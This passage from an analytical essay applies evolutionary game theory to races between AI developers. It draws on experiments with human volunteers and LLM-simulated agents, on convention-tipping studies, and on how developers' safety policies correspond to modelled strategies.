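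Instructions had much larger effects. Telling a model to play a company executive with a high rather than a low tolerance for risk raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among the volunteers, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. A sentence in the prompt can make simulated developers cautious or reckless, so they are poor substitutes for real ones.

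Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found a different mismatch with evolutionary theory in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, where they gave language models the roles of an AI developer, a regulator and a user. When users could not see the regulator's reputation, the evolutionary model usually predicted that users would trust AI while developers broke the rules and regulators let them. GPT-4o agents mostly withheld trust as users and sometimes complied as developers. Mistral Large agents were less optimistic overall.

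### How people change strategy

The race models assume that developers copy others who earn more. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, examined the decisions of 400 people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a square grid. In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout, and in the other 10, their neighbours changed after every interaction. In theory, fixed neighbours help cooperation because cooperators can form clusters and others copy their success. Grujić and colleagues found that people changed strategy in much the same way in both settings, and that the way they did so did not help cooperation.

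This counts most against results that depend on who is connected to whom. In the simulations described earlier, some networks reduced unsafe development because developers copied neighbours with high earnings, including a few very well-connected ones. If people revise their choices differently, those networks may not reduce unsafe development in practice. The calculations for populations in which everyone can meet everyone else do not rely on clusters, but they still depend on some tendency to copy success.

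*The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory also concentrates on low mutation rates, at which a single strategy prevails most of the time. The volunteers in the race were far more varied. Pham and colleagues sorted them by their pattern of play, placing about half in a group that started aggressively and then reacted to the rival, and 39 per cent in a group that started cautiously. The boundaries between the groups were blurred, and people who had run only one race had no chance to converge on one strategy. Still, a model of a young industry should probably begin with a mixture of strategies rather than a uniform convention.

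### Minorities that tip a convention

Experiments on simpler conventions come closer to testing an invasion. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name without communicating. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

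In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members used the new one at the end. In the five groups with a larger share of confederates, the new name won over most of the others. In one comparison, the group where the new name succeeded had only one more confederate than the group where it failed. This is good evidence that a small increase in the size of a committed minority can determine whether it overturns a convention.

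The 25 per cent figure does not apply to AI races, and Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal. In their experiments, any name is as good as another if everyone uses it, so neither of two competing names has a payoff advantage when the population is evenly split. In the early race, by contrast, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. The size of the minority needed to overturn a safe convention should therefore depend on the setback risk and the gain in speed. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (2026), experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in 2021 showed that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

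Applying the learning rule in Centola and colleagues' model to the early race shows how much the payoffs matter. In the model, people remember their last dozen or so partners and choose the name that would have earned them the most. For a large population, this gives a tipping point of 24.3 per cent. Suppose developers likewise choose whatever would have earned more against their last 12 rivals, with s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.75. Unsafe development is the better reply if at least five of the 12 were unsafe, whereas a new name is the better choice only if a majority of the remembered partners used it. A committed unsafe minority of about 14 per cent can then overturn the safe convention, while overturning an unsafe convention takes a committed safe minority of about 38 per cent.

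Under the Fermi rule with β = 10 in units of B/W, the corresponding figures were a little under 10 per cent and about 19 per cent. Both rules make the safe convention easier to overturn at this setback risk, but the number of safe developers needed to reform an unsafe industry differs between them.

The naming experiment also does not show that people imitate success. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and their own earnings, so they could not have copied the highest earner. Yet the Fermi rule would also produce a tipping point of 25 per cent in the naming game, with a β of about 4 if a match is worth 1 more than a mismatch, so we cannot infer how people learn from the tipping point alone.

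Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, cite earlier measurements in populations of language models, where the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model. They then simulated 10,000 agents playing a naming game on networks, with choice probabilities taken from four models. On the network where the number of connections per agent varied most, the median share needed was 3 per cent if the committed agents had the most connections, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest connections.

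This supports the earlier suspicion that a permanently unsafe developer with many rivals could do damage out of proportion to its share of the population. The mechanism is different, though. In the naming game, agents earn points only for matching, and a hub is influential because it takes part in more interactions. In the race model, a hub also earns more than its neighbours, which gives them another reason to copy it.

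*Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that tipping in simulated populations of language models becomes more predictable as the populations grow. With only a handful of AI developers, a precise critical share would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a safe-development convention is overturned, as the fixation probabilities for six developers also suggest.

### What developers' conduct can reveal

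It would be better to learn from AI developers themselves, for instance from their published safety policies. Many clauses that such a policy could contain correspond to strategies in the models. For example, a clause that allows a developer to relax a safeguard once a rival has released a comparable system without one would resemble CS, with two differences. A CS developer always responds to an unsafe rival, whereas the clause only permits a response. CS also returns to safety as soon as the rival does, while a developer using the clause may never restore the safeguard.

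A promise to pause only while holding a clear lead corresponds to a different strategy, being safe when ahead and unsafe when behind. In the earlier example with unequal developers at p_r = 0.75, that strategy could invade a population that always followed precautions. A promise to slow down if others do is ambiguous, because a developer that slows down first and then watches its rivals behaves like CS, while one that waits for them to begin behaves like CAS. Two CAS developers skip precautions for the whole race, even if both promises are sincere.

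Policies may also differ from practice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants acted as governments and AI companies. Three facilitators recalled that the companies in the game typically stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and that deception was common even under agreements to slow down. This illustrates how developers could keep endorsing a safe convention in public after abandoning it in their work, but recollections of role-play are not evidence that real companies deceive anyone.

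Even with accurate information about developers' practices, an outsider would find it hard to tell imitation from shared incentives. As shown earlier, at p_r = 0.75, a new shortcut that raises the pace of unsafe development from 1.5 to 2 removes the invasion barrier. Six developers that each noticed the shortcut might drop their precautions within months of one another without paying attention to the others. To an outsider, this would look like one developer defecting and five copying it.

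The explanations make different predictions if only one developer's incentives change, for example because of a new law in its home country or an investor's ultimatum. The table covers the case in which that developer then skips precautions.

| Why developers change | How the others would respond |
|---|---|
| Retaliation, as in CS | They skip precautions soon after learning what it did, whether or not it profited |
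| Copying success | They are likely to follow if it earns more than they do |
| Conformity | They mostly hold out until several others have changed |
| Shared incentives | They stay as they are, because nothing has changed for them |

Such cases are rare, and rivals could have several of these motives at once. A developer that retaliates may also find that it benefits from cutting corners. But if rivals responded before anyone could know whether the first developer had gained, it would be difficult to explain their response as copying success, unless they had anticipated the result.

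A safe convention's survival after a defection is also weak evidence that it is robust. With six developers and β = 0.1, a lone defector fails to convert the rest 72 per cent of the time at p_r = 0.75 and more than 99 per cent of the time at p_r = 0.90. One failed defection therefore favours p_r = 0.90 over p_r = 0.75 by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. Reaching odds of ten to one would take seven failures in a row, with the same payoffs throughout.
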